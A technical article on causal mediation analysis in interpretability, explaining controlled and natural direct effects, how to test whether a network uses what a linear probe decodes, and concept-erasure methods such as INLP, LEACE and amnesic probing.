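If we hold $X$ at 0 and raise $M$ from 0 to 1, $Y$ changes by 1. This change is the effect of the mediator, and it would be the same if $X$ had no influence on $M$. An indirect effect of $X$ has to depend on how far $X$ would have moved $M$. The formulas for the PIE and TIE therefore take the value $M$ would have in one situation and use it in another. For example, an untreated patient is given the amount of aspirin they *would have* taken if treated. According to Pearl, before this definition the idea of an indirect effect seemed to have no operational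 meaning outside linear models, beyond the claim that direct and total effects differ.

The total effect minus a CDE is not always an indirect effect. In the example, subtraction gives one when we hold $M$ at 0 or 1, because those are the values $M$ takes by itself before and after the change. Subtracting the CDE at $M = 0$ leaves 3, the TIE, and subtracting the CDE at $M = 1$ leaves 1, the PIE. But if we hold $M$ at 2, the CDE is 5 and the subtraction leaves −1. That can't be an indirect effect, because $X$ raises $M$, and raising $M$ always raises $Y$.

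If $M$ is instead always 1, whatever the value of $X$, the total effect of $X$ is $4 - 1 = 3$, and the CDE at $M = 0$ is still 1. Subtracting the CDE from the total effect leaves 2, even though $X$ no longer affects $M$ and so cannot have any indirect effect. The 2 comes from the interaction between $X$ and the fixed value $M = 1$.

Epidemiologists often make this mistake, according to *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004). They usually estimate the effect of an exposure, estimate it again after adjusting for a suspected mediator, and attribute any reduction to the mediator. One study, for example, found that the association between education and breast cancer shrank after adjustment for childbearing and other reproductive factors, and concluded that known risk factors largely explained the association.

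Kaufman and colleagues showed that the method can fail even in a randomised trial with no confounding. In one type of case they list, the exposure does not affect the mediator, but the mediator could make the exposure unnecessary. For example, a patient's cholesterol might stay high with or without a cholesterol drug, while the drug protects the patient from heart disease in some other way. If this patient would be safe at normal cholesterol even without the drug, the CDE with cholesterol held at normal is zero. Subtracting it from the total effect then attributes the whole benefit to lower cholesterol, even though the drug never lowered it.

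The subtraction is reliable only if the exposure and the mediator do not interact in any individual. *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (Ferreira and Assaad, 2024) describes CDEs as of little use in mediation analysis, because they do not in general divide up the total effect. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find what share of an effect takes each path, but a CDE can still be used to find out whether an outcome responds to a cause when the mediator cannot change.

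### What studies of people have to assume

Because researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, they have to compare different people and assume the comparison is fair. Studies of direct and indirect effects generally rely on four assumptions.

- There is no confounding: once researchers have adjusted for what they measured, nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. Natural effects also require this for the cause and the mediator. Randomising the drug is not enough, because patients still choose their own aspirin, and those in more pain may take more of it and also recover more slowly.
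- There is one well-defined intervention for each value of a variable, an assumption known as consistency. It fails if people who choose a treatment respond to it differently from people who are assigned to it. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that a CDE has no meaning when nobody can describe a definite way of setting the mediator.
- Every relevant combination of values is possible for every kind of person in the study, which is called positivity. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a health programme with group sessions that some patients physically cannot attend. The data then contain nothing about how the programme would affect such patients.
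- For natural effects, the outcome that a person would have in one hypothetical world is independent of the mediator value that the person would have in another, given what researchers have measured.

In the aspirin example, the last assumption means that among similar patients, the amount of aspirin a patient would take *untreated* does not help predict how the patient would fare with the drug and a given dose of aspirin. This could easily fail, for instance if people prone to headaches also respond differently to the drug and nobody recorded who they were. No randomised experiment could check it, since a patient cannot be treated and untreated at once. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes a long controversy over the assumption. That controversy prompted Robins and Richardson to develop a kind of causal graph that avoids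 comparisons across worlds.

CDEs need only the first three assumptions. Of these, researchers can check positivity by looking for gaps in their data, but they have to judge confounding from background knowledge. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) points out that the independence assumptions cannot be tested with data.

### Running the same input twice

Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, remarks that measuring the NDE in people would mean testing the same patients twice, which is rarely possible. Even a trial that gave every patient both conditions in turn would not be enough. Robins and Greenland showed that direct and indirect effects cannot be separated without special assumptions if the researcher controls only the exposure. In such a trial, the researcher sees how much aspirin each patient takes with and without the drug, but never sees a patient take the drug together with the amount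 of aspirin they took without it.

A researcher who studies a neural network can do both things. The weights are fixed, so the network has no memory of an earlier run, and the researcher can overwrite the mediator as well as the cause. Four runs on one input are enough for every quantity in the table:

1. Set the cause to $x^*$, let the mediator respond, and record $M_{x^*}$ and the outcome.
2. Set the cause to $x$, let the mediator respond, and record $M_x$ and the outcome.
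3. Set the cause to $x$ and the mediator to the recorded $M_{x^*}$.
4. Set the cause to $x^*$ and the mediator to the recorded $M_x$.

The difference between runs 2 and 1 is the total effect, between 3 and 1 the NDE, between 4 and 1 the PIE, and between 2 and 3 the TIE. A CDE at any other value of $m$ takes two more runs.

These comparisons are not confounded, because the researcher sets the cause and the mediator, and nothing else about the input differs between runs. They also don't require the assumption of independence across worlds. Epidemiologists need that assumption to estimate the outcome of run 3 from other people's data, but here the researcher can get the outcome by running the network.

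Being able to repeat a run does not guarantee the other two assumptions, consistency and positivity. Consistency holds if the mediator is a whole activation, because there is only one way to write a particular vector into the network. It can fail if the mediator is a concept such as "country", since several different edits might count as setting the country to France. On positivity, the network will return an output for any combination of values, but no real input would produce some of these combinations, and we may learn little from them about how the network normally works.

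Repeating the run also brings the two kinds of direct effect together. Call the input $u$, and let $m_0 = M_{x^*}(u)$ be the mediator's recorded baseline value, which is now just a known number or vector. Setting the mediator to the value it already has changes nothing, so

$$Y_{x^*}(u) = Y_{x^*m_0}(u).$$

Substituting this into the definition of the NDE gives

$$\text{NDE}(u) = Y_{xm_0}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u) = Y_{xm_0}(u) - Y_{x^*m_0}(u) = \text{CDE}(m_0;\,u).$$

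For a single input, then, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with the mediator at its baseline value.

The NDE and the CDE can differ again when researchers average over many inputs, because each input has its own baseline value of $M$. In the equation $Y = X + M + 2XM$, suppose that this value is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The NDE is 1 for the first half and 3 for the second, so its average is 2. The CDE at $M = 0$ is 1 for every input. Researchers measure the average NDE if they restore each input's own baseline value, and the CDE at a given constant if they set $M$ to that constant for all inputs.

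## How can a probe's claim be tested as a controlled direct effect?

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should first name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question. A controlled direct effect (CDE) can be the estimand for the claim that a network uses what a probe decodes.

The probe's direction can serve as either the cause we change or the mediator we hold fixed in Pearl's definition of a controlled direct effect. Each choice gives a different test. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, though they didn't call them tests of controlled direct effects.

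### Splitting the activation

Let $u$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Any activation splits into two parts,

$$h = c\,u + r, \qquad c = u \cdot h, \qquad r = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

A linear probe uses only the number $c$, the coordinate. Two activations with the same $c$ get the same score, however much they differ in the rest, $r$. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, $c$ takes up one dimension and $r$ takes up the other 4,095.

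Later layers also take input from the other token positions, so $r$ includes the activations there too. The output is then a function of the two parts, $Y = f(c, r)$. The values are $c$ and $r$ in the base run, and $c'$ and $r'$ in the source run. For the Colosseum and Louvre sentences from the first section, $c$ was $+3$ and $c'$ was $-2$.

### Design A: change the coordinate, hold the rest

Design A treats the coordinate as the cause:

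$$\text{CDE}_A = f(c', r) - f(c, r).$$

This is the one-direction patch from the first section. Pearl's formal definition holds fixed every other variable that feeds directly into the outcome, which here means holding $r$ fixed. He quotes a 1996 American ruling on employment discrimination, in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race, with everything else the same. Design A tests whether the network would give the same output with a different coordinate and everything else the same. If we treat the coordinate as a mediator between the input and the output, this quantity is what *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) calls a "controlled mediator effect".

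If the effect isn't zero, the coordinate has its own route to the output. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested for such a route using a probe that predicts whether there is an incoming carry as a model does arithmetic. The experimenters moved the coordinate to its average value for the opposite case without changing anything perpendicular to it. They measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the opposite carry would give, then subtracted the average shift produced by moving along three random perpendicular directions. The result was negative. The paper limits this conclusion to one token and one layer, and allows that carry information may still matter to the model.

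If changing a probe's coordinate has no effect on the output, the model may still use the concept. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "[name] was born in 19" and swapped one coordinate between people born in different decades. When they used the direction of an ordinary least-squares probe, the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the source person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. When they used a direction trained on the outcomes of the swaps, the error fell to 6.4. Later layers evidently use birth-year information at that site, but the probe's direction doesn't capture it.

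### Design B: change the concept, hold the coordinate

Design B treats the concept in the input as the cause and holds the coordinate at some value $m$:

$$\text{CDE}_B(m) = f(m, r') - f(m, r).$$

For example, we could run the Louvre sentence but keep the "Italy" coordinate at the Colosseum's $+3$ throughout. If the model still answers "Paris", it gets that answer from something other than this coordinate.

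The useful comparison is with the total effect, $f(c', r') - f(c, r)$. If we hold the coordinate at its base value, $m = c$, the part of the effect that disappears is

$$\text{TE} - \text{CDE}_B(c) = f(c', r') - f(c, r').$$

This is the total indirect effect through the coordinate. We would measure the same effect with design A if we held the rest at its source value instead of its base value. We can therefore get both numbers by swapping the coordinate once in each run of the pair.

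Design B needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and a control for the act of holding something fixed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on attention heads. The experimenters ablated one head while freezing four later heads that seemed to pass on its influence. In the 20% of cases most affected by dust, freezing those heads removed 3.0% of the ablation's effect, while freezing four unrelated heads increased the effect by 4.1%. Without this control, it would be hard to tell whether the 3.0% was more than a side effect of freezing. The experimenters concluded that the four suspected heads do not carry most of the first head's influence.

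*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) comes close to running both designs on one representation, with a subspace instead of a single coordinate. The subspace represents the relation that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Replacing only the part of the activation inside the subspace changed many answers to fit another relation, which is the effect design A tests for. Replacing everything outside the subspace had little effect. This second patch resembles design B because the concept's part keeps its base value while the rest takes its source value, but it covers only one site, not the whole source run.

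### What each design can support

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same coordinate. Suppose a network stores a concept twice, as $c$ and $d$. Both are 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present, and the probe uses only $c$.

Let the output be the larger of the two numbers. Design A starts from a base run without the concept and changes $c$ from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, so $c$ can affect the output. Design B adds the concept to the input but holds $c$ at 0. The output still rises by 1 because $d$ is now 1, so the concept's effect on the output doesn't require $c$.

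If the output is instead the smaller of the two numbers, changing $c$ alone does nothing because $d$ is still 0, so design A finds no effect. In design B, holding $c$ at 0 keeps the output at 0, and the whole effect disappears. A researcher who ran only design A would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on $c$.

In both cases, the two designs give different results because the coordinate interacts with the rest. Without that interaction, the effect in design A equals the part that disappears in design B.

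An effect in design A therefore supports the claim that later layers take input from the coordinate. It doesn't show that the concept normally acts through the coordinate, since the concept may barely move it in ordinary text. The loss in design B supports the claim that the concept's effect on this output depends on the coordinate. A researcher needs design B to explain why a model answered "Rome", but design A is enough to check whether a probe's direction has any downstream effect. Design A also requires no matched inputs if the new value is a class average.

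### Gradients and covariances

There is a general reason why an accurate probe can fail these tests. For a small edit $\delta$ to the activation,

$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + g \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the vector that lists how fast the output changes with each entry of $h$. If the edit moves the coordinate by a small amount $\Delta c$, the output changes by about $\Delta c\,(g \cdot u)$. For a larger move we add up the small steps:

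$$f(c', r) - f(c, r) = \int_{c}^{c'} u \cdot \nabla f(s\,u + r)\, ds.$$

If the gradient stays perpendicular to the probe's direction all along the line from $c$ to $c'$, the CDE is zero.

The probe's weights come from a different calculation. For a least-squares probe with label $z$, they are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(h, z),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Emneby and colleagues write this out along the principal components, which are perpendicular axes chosen so that the activations are uncorrelated between them. Along each one, the weight is

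$$w_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(h_i, z)}{\text{Var}(h_i) + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large weights. A component gets a large weight if it varies with the label and varies little otherwise.

The formula for the probe's weights doesn't include the function $f$, and the gradient doesn't depend on the label, so the weights and the gradient need not agree. If we trained the probe on different texts, the weights could change while the network stayed the same. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions that separate prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use, varying the wording around the task. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two directions from different wordings had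 a cosine of only 0.37.

Training can still align the gradient with the probe's weights. If a network's own task is to output the probed label, training pushes its later layers towards the same statistically best combination of features that the probe finds. There is less reason to expect this alignment for a concept such as tense or part of speech, which is at most a step towards predicting the next word.

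### A network with two coordinates

An invented example makes the gap easy to calculate. Let the concept $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the activation have two coordinates,

$$h_1 = z + \varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = z + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviations 1 and 0.5. The output is $Y = 2h_1$, so the network ignores $h_2$.

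A probe on $h_2$ alone predicts the concept from the sign of $h_2$. It is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time. For $h_1$, the margin is one standard deviation and the accuracy is 84.1%. A researcher who chose the coordinate with the higher accuracy would therefore choose $h_2$, which the network ignores.

A probe on both coordinates does a little better than a probe on either one alone. The two class averages differ by $(2, 2)$. Dividing each entry by that coordinate's noise variance, 1 or 0.25, gives $(2, 8)$, so the best direction for the probe is $(1, 4)$. Along this direction, each class average is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ standard deviations from the boundary, which gives an accuracy of 98.7%. The gradient is $(2, 0)$, about 76 degrees from the probe's direction.

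To patch the average change along the probe's direction, we first scale it to length one, which gives $u = (1, 4)/\sqrt{17}$. When the concept changes from $-1$ to $+1$, the coordinate along $u$ rises on average by

$$u \cdot (2, 2) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 2.43.$$

Adding this much of $u$ to the activation raises $h_1$ by $10/17 \approx 0.59$ and $h_2$ by $40/17 \approx 2.35$. The output rises by $2 \times 0.59 \approx 1.18$. The concept itself changes the output by 4, so the most accurate possible linear probe recovers 29% of the effect.

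The table shows the results of both designs and also includes the direction of the difference between the class averages, $(1, 1)$. In design B, the concept changes and the noise stays the same.

| Direction | Accuracy | Output change when the coordinate moves (design A) | Output change left when the coordinate is fixed (design B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | 84.1% | 4 | 0 |
| $h_2$ alone | 97.7% | 0 | 4 |
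| Best probe, $(1, 4)$ | 98.7% | 1.18 | 2.82 |
| Mean difference, $(1, 1)$ | 96.3% | 4 | 0 |

The network is linear and has no interactions, so in each row the last two numbers add up to 4.

The mean difference recovers the whole effect because it moves every coordinate by its average change, including the ones that the network uses. In any linear network, this recovers the concept's full average effect, even if most of the mean difference lies in coordinates that the network ignores. Full recovery therefore doesn't show that a direction has isolated the coordinate that the network uses. A direction can also recover more than the whole effect: along the line halfway between $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the same kind of patch moves the output by 4.83, more than the concept does. So the number from design A is not automatically a share of the concept's effect.

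Tests on real models show a similar gap, though not for every concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference in three language models. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference between true and false answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it did about as well as the mean difference. This measure differs from patching the average change, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the 29% above.

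The mean difference isn't a safe choice either. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the mean difference separated the activations better than any other direction tested, but steering with it raised the score for the intended behaviour only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering with the average of four separate probes raised the score to 0.530. Transformers are not linear, and steering at a chosen strength does not limit the edit to the change the concept would make. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that refitting a probe on activations from before a rescaling step left its accuracy unchanged but halved its effect on the model's behaviour.

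### Choosing the held values

The value at which we hold the other coordinate doesn't matter in the two-coordinate network, but it can matter in a transformer, and common methods set it without the researcher noticing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put different ablations on one scale. They took pairs of true and false statements and recorded a unit's activation on both. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one, then setting the unit to $v$ gives a dose of

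$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the unit unchanged, $0$ puts it at the midpoint between the two statements' values, and $-1$ gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a unit has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Ablating it to zero during the true statement gives a dose of $-4$, which replaces the "true" signal with a "false" signal four times as strong as normal, rather than removing the signal. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average, but it can also give a large dose when a pair's two activations are close.

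A unit's apparent effect can depend on the value at which another unit is held. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9 logits as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal from two earlier neurons. The replacement value for the neuron came from a run with the same change to the earlier neurons, so the size of the edit changed along with the held value, and this is not quite a comparison of CDEs at different held values. Still, a researcher would have concluded that the neuron opposes the correct verdict if they had tested it only in the unedited network, and that it supports the verdict if they had tested it only after a strong ablation.

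For a probe, the natural choice is to hold the rest of the activation at its value from the base run, then repeat the test with the rest held at its value from the source run. A large difference between the two results suggests that the probed coordinate interacts with the rest. Holding the rest at an average over many inputs is harder to justify, because the average may not resemble the activation for any of them. Even with base-run values, there may be no real input that produces the coordinate's new value together with the old rest, and this problem becomes serious for distributed representations.

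The researcher also has to decide which variables after the edit to hold fixed. In design A, all later layers respond freely. Other studies freeze some of them and still call the result a direct effect. *HydraHead* (2026), for instance, freezes every later attention output but lets the MLPs respond. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured how much this choice can affect the result. They edited one neuron so that Qwen3-4B answered 15 instead of 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. Replacing the output of one later attention head restored 17, and so did replacing the outputs of the other heads together. The two replacements made similar immediate contributions, but their final effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119. This difference shrank to 0.0025 when Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last MLPs fixed, so almost all of it came from how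 later layers responded.

### Averages and layers

A coordinate can affect every output and still have an average CDE of zero. Suppose half the prompts ask "Is this statement true?" and the other half ask "Is this statement false?" Moving a truth coordinate up might raise the logit of "yes" by 2 in the first half and lower it by 2 in the second, so the average effect is 0.

One solution is to measure each change in the output towards the answer that the edit *should* produce, as in the carry experiment. Another is to average the absolute changes, as Emneby and colleagues do. Absolute changes can't cancel, but almost any edit to an activation changes the output a little, so their average is hardly ever zero and must be compared with the average for edits of the same size along random directions.

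Effects can also cancel within a single run, as with the contraceptive pill. Ahmad and colleagues picked 81 later units for their links to words about truth and falsity, and 52 of them worked against the signal from the main truth neurons. Design A gives only the net effect of all the routes from the coordinate.

The result also applies only to the layer where the researcher made the edit, because the activations, the probe direction and the function $f$ computed by the layers above all differ from layer to layer. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that BERT moves information about grammatical number from a noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. If we edit the noun's activation at layer 2, the edit can still reach the verb. If we edit it at layer 9, design A holds fixed the copies already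 made at other positions. The effect could then be close to zero, even though the model relied on the noun's number a few layers earlier. A probe might decode the number from the noun equally well at both layers.

### What published studies report

As of late 2026, no published study appears to report a controlled direct effect for a probe under that name. Interpretability research has mostly used natural effects since at least *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). That study changed a word such as "nurse" to "man" while holding a neuron or attention head at its original value, to measure how much of the effect on gender bias did not pass through that component. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines total, direct and indirect effects for neural networks, and its direct effect is the natural one. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic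 Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports the same three quantities for each layer.

Other work comes close to testing a probe's claim as a controlled direct effect (CDE). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that shifts in confidence account for 71.0% of the effect of steering on whether a model declines to answer, but this is a mediated share, not a CDE. Jin and Rinard apply mediation analysis to probes, but the outcome they measure is the probe's accuracy, not the network's output. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) tests whether models can calculate a CDE from a description of the weather and crop yields.

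The difference is partly in name, since the natural direct effect for a single input is already a CDE. The carry and birth-year experiments have the form of design A, although neither paper describes its result as a direct effect. To report such results as CDEs, researchers would mainly need to state which values they held fixed and give the effects before averaging them.

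## What does removing the decoded information show?

The carry and birth-year experiments moved a coordinate to a new value. A more common way to test a probe is concept erasure, which means removing the information the probe decodes and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task. For a single direction, this is the ablation from the first section, which gives every input the same coordinate, so later layers cannot use that coordinate to tell Italian landmarks from French ones. It is design B with one held value for all inputs, except that erasure studies usually report the network's loss of accuracy rather than how much of the concept's effect remains.

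Erasing one probe's direction rarely removes a concept completely, because a new probe can often decode it from the remaining directions. Erasure methods differ in how they handle this and in how much other information they delete.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

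1. Train a linear probe for the concept, with weights $w$.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that $w$ maps to zero, by setting its coordinate along $w$ to zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats always guessing the most common label.

A probe for a concept with many classes has a weight vector for each class, so a single round can remove dozens of directions.

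Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the gender associations of GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small MLP still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can decode.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the loop with a formula. The paper proves that activations are linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation. For the usual (convex) training losses, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So if all the class averages are equal, the probe does best by giving every input the same score.

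For a concept with two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar{h})}{w \cdot d}\; d,$$

where $w$ is the least-squares probe, $\bar{h}$ the average activation and $d$ the difference between the two class averages. The edit sets the probe's coordinate to its average for every input, but it moves the activation along $d$ instead of along $w$. Of all the edits of this general form (a matrix plus a constant) that achieve linear guardedness, it changes the activations least on average. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the averages, and doesn't cover nonlinear probes.

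The two-coordinate network from the previous section shows why the choice of method matters. There, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each contained the concept plus independent noise, and the best probe was $(1, 4)$. INLP starts by removing that direction. A probe on the one direction left is still right 77% of the time, so INLP removes that too, and every activation becomes zero. LEACE instead gives

$$h' = \left(\tfrac{4}{5}(h_1 - h_2),\; -\tfrac{1}{5}(h_1 - h_2)\right).$$

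The concept cancels out of $h_1 - h_2$, leaving only noise. If the network's output is $h_1 - h_2$, then it doesn't depend on the concept, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. INLP sets it to zero for every input, and a researcher could easily mistake this damage for evidence that the network used the concept.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's activations, passed the result to the matrix that turns activations into words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They did this both with the word visible in the input and with it masked.

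One control removed the same number of random directions instead. The other gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained the output matrix. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

These are the results with the word visible, in percent. Without any edit, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
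|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. But this result depends on using raw accuracies. If we first subtract the share of the most common label from each accuracy, the rank correlation in this table is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish that accuracy predicts damage, and the properties whose removal did the most damage also had the most directions removed.

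Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a network may not rely on information that can be decoded from it. Probes beat always guessing the most common label by about 25 points, yet removing the boundary information did not reduce the network's accuracy. With the word masked, the same removal reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did, so the result depends on the task.

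Where removal reduced accuracy, the errors were consistent with losing the removed information. With the word masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". General damage to the representations would be less likely to produce this pattern.

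### Repeating the experiment with smaller edits

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves only 30. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on class averages removes gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the rest of the space less. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran amnesic probing with this method and with LEACE, each of which removed at most 45 directions. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, with the random control in brackets.

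| Property | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this rerun, INLP failed its control for two of the three properties because removing random directions did even more damage, while LEACE passed for all three. The rerun therefore still supports the claim that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller than the 2020 figures suggested, and fine part of speech now matters more than dependency labels. The choice of method can also change where a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* erased part of speech from one layer at a time, the damage peaked at layer 11, compared with layer 6 for INLP.

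A small edit passes the random control more easily, because a few random directions usually contain little of the variation in the activations. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a stricter control that matched the random edit to the real one in energy as well as in number of directions. It used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from each layer of BERT. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one test from 59% to 45.7%. The damage was specific to the erased concept in 8 of 11 checks.

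### Finding the encoding of number that BERT uses

Lasri and colleagues tested BERT on a task that can't be solved without the property they erased, grammatical number. The model had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [verb] to the movies", where the correct verb depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural. They distinguished a functional encoding, which the model uses, from a spurious one, which only a probe uses.

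Probes decoded number almost perfectly from nouns and from visible verbs at every layer, and a single probe trained on both did equally well. Even so, BERT evidently uses separate subspaces for number in nouns and in verbs. The researchers used INLP to learn which directions to erase for each kind of word, and then swapped them. Erasing the noun directions from the noun destroyed BERT's ability to choose the right verb. Erasing the verb directions from the noun had little effect, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the masked verb's position. These swapped erasures are also a good control for general damage, because they used the same method and did little harm.

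The results by layer show especially clearly that decodable information is not always used. Erasing grammatical number from the noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it from the masked verb's position did so only after layer 9. In the last layers, a probe can still decode the number from the noun almost perfectly, but BERT no longer needs it there to choose the verb.

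### Damage without use

Erasure can also hurt the performance of a network that doesn't use the concept, if the edit removes something correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even under ideal conditions. Suppose some features depend only on the concept and are enough to classify every example correctly. A probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples, will still put weight on a correlated feature if that feature helps to separate those nearest examples. Projecting out the probe's direction then also damages the correlated feature.

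To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so using it would not have helped the classifiers fit the data. They then applied INLP with data in which the concept was correlated with the task. In a task about contradiction, where the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. In two Twitter tasks it fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers used the concept. Like the networks in the tense experiments, these classifiers might still have responded to the concept by accident, but that seems unlikely to explain a fall to chance.

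A more careful method can't remove the problem entirely. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that an eraser faces a forced choice whenever the concept $Z$ is correlated with the task label $W$ (both binary). Suppose that the concept is not linearly decodable among inputs with the same task label, so that the average activation depends only on $W$. Call the two averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and let $\pi_z$ be the probability that $W = 1$ when $Z = z$. The difference between the averages for the two values of the concept is then

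$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since $\pi_1 \neq \pi_0$, the two task averages must be equal, and no linear classifier can do the task. An eraser that removes the linear signal for the concept across the whole dataset must therefore either remove the linear signal for the task too or leave the concept decodable among inputs with the same task label.

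He and colleagues give the medical example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Erasing "chest tube" from X-ray embeddings with LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They then equalised the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as before. Most of the original loss therefore came from deleting information about the diagnosis.

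A drop in performance after removal can even contradict the hypothesis that motivated the test. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small language model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a forced choice involving a repeated name. A direction that encoded the repetition was a plausible cause of the errors. If it had caused them, removing it should have raised the accuracy of 31.7%. Instead, accuracy fell to 29.0%, and subtracting more of the direction lowered it further. A researcher who checked only whether performance changed would have counted this as confirmation.

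### Use without damage

If erasing information doesn't hurt a network's performance, the network may have used another copy of it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removed a direction that encoded whether a statement was true, but a probe could still fully decode the statement's truth from the activation's components perpendicular to that direction. Replacing the whole activation flipped every answer, so the model was using something at that site. The paper calls its ablation result uninterpretable rather than negative, which is the right conclusion whenever the erased concept can still be decoded.

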